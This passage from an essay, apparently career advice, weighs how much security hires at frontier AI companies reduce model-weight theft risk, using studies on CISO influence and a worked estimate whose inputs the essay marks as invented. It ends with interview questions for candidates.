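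The most careful evidence comes from Gao (2023), a doctoral dissertation titled *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*. It found that companies with greater security awareness tended to have lower operating income, and that the link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. This suggests that a CISO who reports outside IT makes security less costly to the business, but it is not evidence that intruders succeed less often.

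Almost all CISOs now have access to the board, so access alone is little evidence of influence. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 95 per cent of CISOs gave their boards regular updates, while the boards mostly listened. Claims of closeness to the chief executive also need checking. The software company Splunk (2025) first published that 82 per cent of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, then corrected this to say that they "interact directly" with the chief executive.

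Expert directors don't always help either. Gao studied how quickly listed companies told the Securities and Exchange Commission about data breaches. Companies that paid their technology executives more gave notice sooner, and those that paid their other executives more gave notice later. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first effect and strengthened the second. The study covers only disclosure, but it is a reason not to assume that one expert director, such as Paul Nakasone at OpenAI, will take the security team's side.

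There is less evidence on tenure, and most of it concerns CIOs. Istari's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarises a study in which companies had fewer breaches when the CIO had been in that role longer, but more when the CIO had spent a long time at the company in other jobs. Hildreth gives CISOs' average tenure as nine years, but that probably covers a career rather than one job, since most of them had been CISO at several organisations. Nearly seven in ten were open to moving within a year. Dane Stuckey has been at OpenAI for only two years, so there is not yet much evidence from AI companies.

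Breaches change companies more reliably than a single hire does. Gao found that companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American firms, were more likely to put a CISO in top management after a breach of their own, or when others in their industry had done so. *The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja and Rosso, 2017) looked at companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. Those in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while those who replaced an earlier CISO tended to report to the CIO. The post may lose rank as memory of a breach fades, but the data don't follow one post over time, and the two groups may be different kinds of company.

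Other executives' backgrounds matter too. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer reported breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. This should favour AI companies, whose leaders are mostly technical.

Their expertise may also deprive a security chief of an advantage that CISOs have elsewhere. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) is based on interviews with 15 CISOs and six other senior leaders at 18 companies, mostly multinationals based in Britain. The other leaders generally accepted the CISO's recommendations because they couldn't judge the subject themselves, and the CISO gained influence by interpreting it for them. But the CISO's position was precarious, because the CISO often took the blame when something went wrong. The interviewer was himself a CISO who found participants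 through professional contacts, and only one of the companies was in technology. In an AI company the executives understand computers and can also ask a model for a second opinion. Brockman had ChatGPT check his personal website, and it found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes. A CISO who relied on executives not understanding security would not last long with such a boss, though one with good evidence might persuade him faster.

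These findings apply best to AI companies where they concern people, such as a manager's conflict of interest or a company's sudden generosity after a breach. Findings that measure success by the number of publicly reported breaches apply poorly, because the theft of model weights may never become public. An AI company could have an excellent record by that measure even if a foreign intelligence service had copied everything it had.

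### A worked estimate

Rough numbers make it easier to compare different jobs. The leverage of a hire is:

(risk removed if the company takes the advice × chance that it takes the advice) − what a replacement would have achieved

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will steal a company's best model within two years. The table shows each effect as a reduction in that chance, in percentage points. All the inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them.

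| | Adviser | Engineer who builds controls | Security head with a release veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the company takes the advice | 5 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Chance that it does | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Expected result | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Replacement's result | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Leverage | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A replacement would achieve 80 per cent as much as the adviser, because many people can write a sound memo. A replacement for the engineer would achieve only 50 per cent as much, because the skill is scarce and the post might stay empty for months. For the security head the figure is 75 per cent, because the company would certainly find some experienced executive. For an engineer, "taking the advice" means that the control goes live and stays on.

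The security head achieves the most in total, but hiring the engineer makes the most difference. That ranking depends on the inputs, so the next table shows the results of changing one input at a time from a pessimistic to an optimistic value.

| Input that changes | Adviser's leverage | Engineer's leverage | Security head's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed (3 to 8 points; 1 to 3; 4 to 8) | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
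| Chance that the company takes the advice (5 to 50%; 60 to 95%; 10 to 80%) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.15 to 1.2 |
| Replacement's share (90 to 50%; 90 to 20%; 90 to 50%) | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 1.28 | 0.24 to 1.2 |

For both the adviser and the security head, the chance that the company takes the advice matters most, though for the security head the replacement matters almost as much. If the chief executive overrides nine vetoes in ten, the security head's leverage falls to 0.15, the same as the adviser's. An adviser would have more than three times as much leverage at a company that takes 50 per cent of such advice as at one that takes 15 per cent.

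The estimate for the engineer depends most on who would otherwise do the job. 80,000 Hours says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that a company offers someone a job because it expects them to do it better than the next candidate. Both points are fair, but the uncertainty is a reason to try several values for replaceability. The replacement may also be AI. Brockman writes that AI now handles almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. If AI could also do 80 per cent of what the engineer does, the engineer's leverage would drop from 0.8 to 0.32. AI would probably replace less of the work of people who design controls, or decide when to stop a test, than of people who sort alerts.

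The formula treats the amount of risk the advice would remove and its chance of success as separate, but the measures that remove the most risk usually cause the most trouble and meet the most resistance. An adviser might do better by asking for less. A modest measure that removes 2 points and has a 60 per cent chance of success gives an expected reduction of 1.2 points, compared with 0.75 for the ambitious one.

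If a good security team lends credibility to a reckless company, that harm should be subtracted from the benefit of each hire. A harm of 0.2 points would mean the adviser's job does more harm than good, while the other two would still be worthwhile. 80,000 Hours and its critics disagree mostly about how large this harm is, and security jobs are more likely than most to outweigh it.

### Questions to ask before accepting a post

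A candidate can't measure how likely a company is to take their advice, but can learn something about it in an interview. Four questions are especially useful.

- *To whom does the CISO report?* It also helps to know what else that person answers for, especially if it includes launch dates. Hunt Scanlon's article of the same name on the IANS survey adds that a "dotted line", meaning a secondary reporting relationship, often matters as much as the direct one. A good follow-up is to ask what the board did after the CISO's last briefing.
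- *Who can override a block, and does anyone record it?* If any research manager can do so with a message, the block is only advice. A good system names the person who overrode it, gives a reason and sets an end date. A candidate can also ask how many exceptions are open now and whether the number is rising.
- *What did the company last delay for security, and for how long?* An ordinary example, such as a new research cluster that opened two weeks late, is more encouraging than a famous pause after a public incident, because nobody outside was pressing for it. Interviewers can describe the length and kind of delay without revealing secrets. If nobody can think of one, the company either has remarkably good security or seldom lets it interfere.
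- *What became of the last person who escalated?* Privacy may prevent a full answer, but an interviewer can usually say whether the person still works there and whether anything changed. Former employees are likely to be franker, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

Who would otherwise be hired matters most for engineering posts, so a candidate for one should also ask how long the job has been open and who does the work now. A year-long vacancy is a better sign that the hire would make a difference than many excellent applicants.

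Asking a researcher the same questions as the security team is useful, because researchers have to work under the controls. 80,000 Hours warns that a company's employees are mostly honest but work there because they believe in its decisions, and recommends looking for costly signs, such as large expenditures. For security, one such sign could be the number of permanent staff who protect the company's own systems, excluding borrowed engineers and people who work on security products.

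Candidates should also get a written offer that states which systems they will protect and what decisions they can make. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other positions, and a title such as "head of cyber" could cover either the company's own defences or its sales.

Candidates should know how long they could manage without the salary. Pay at frontier AI companies often rewards people for staying, and 80,000 Hours reports that some stay longer than they think they should. A security head who can't afford to resign will find it harder to refuse when the chief executive asks for a security exception just before a launch.
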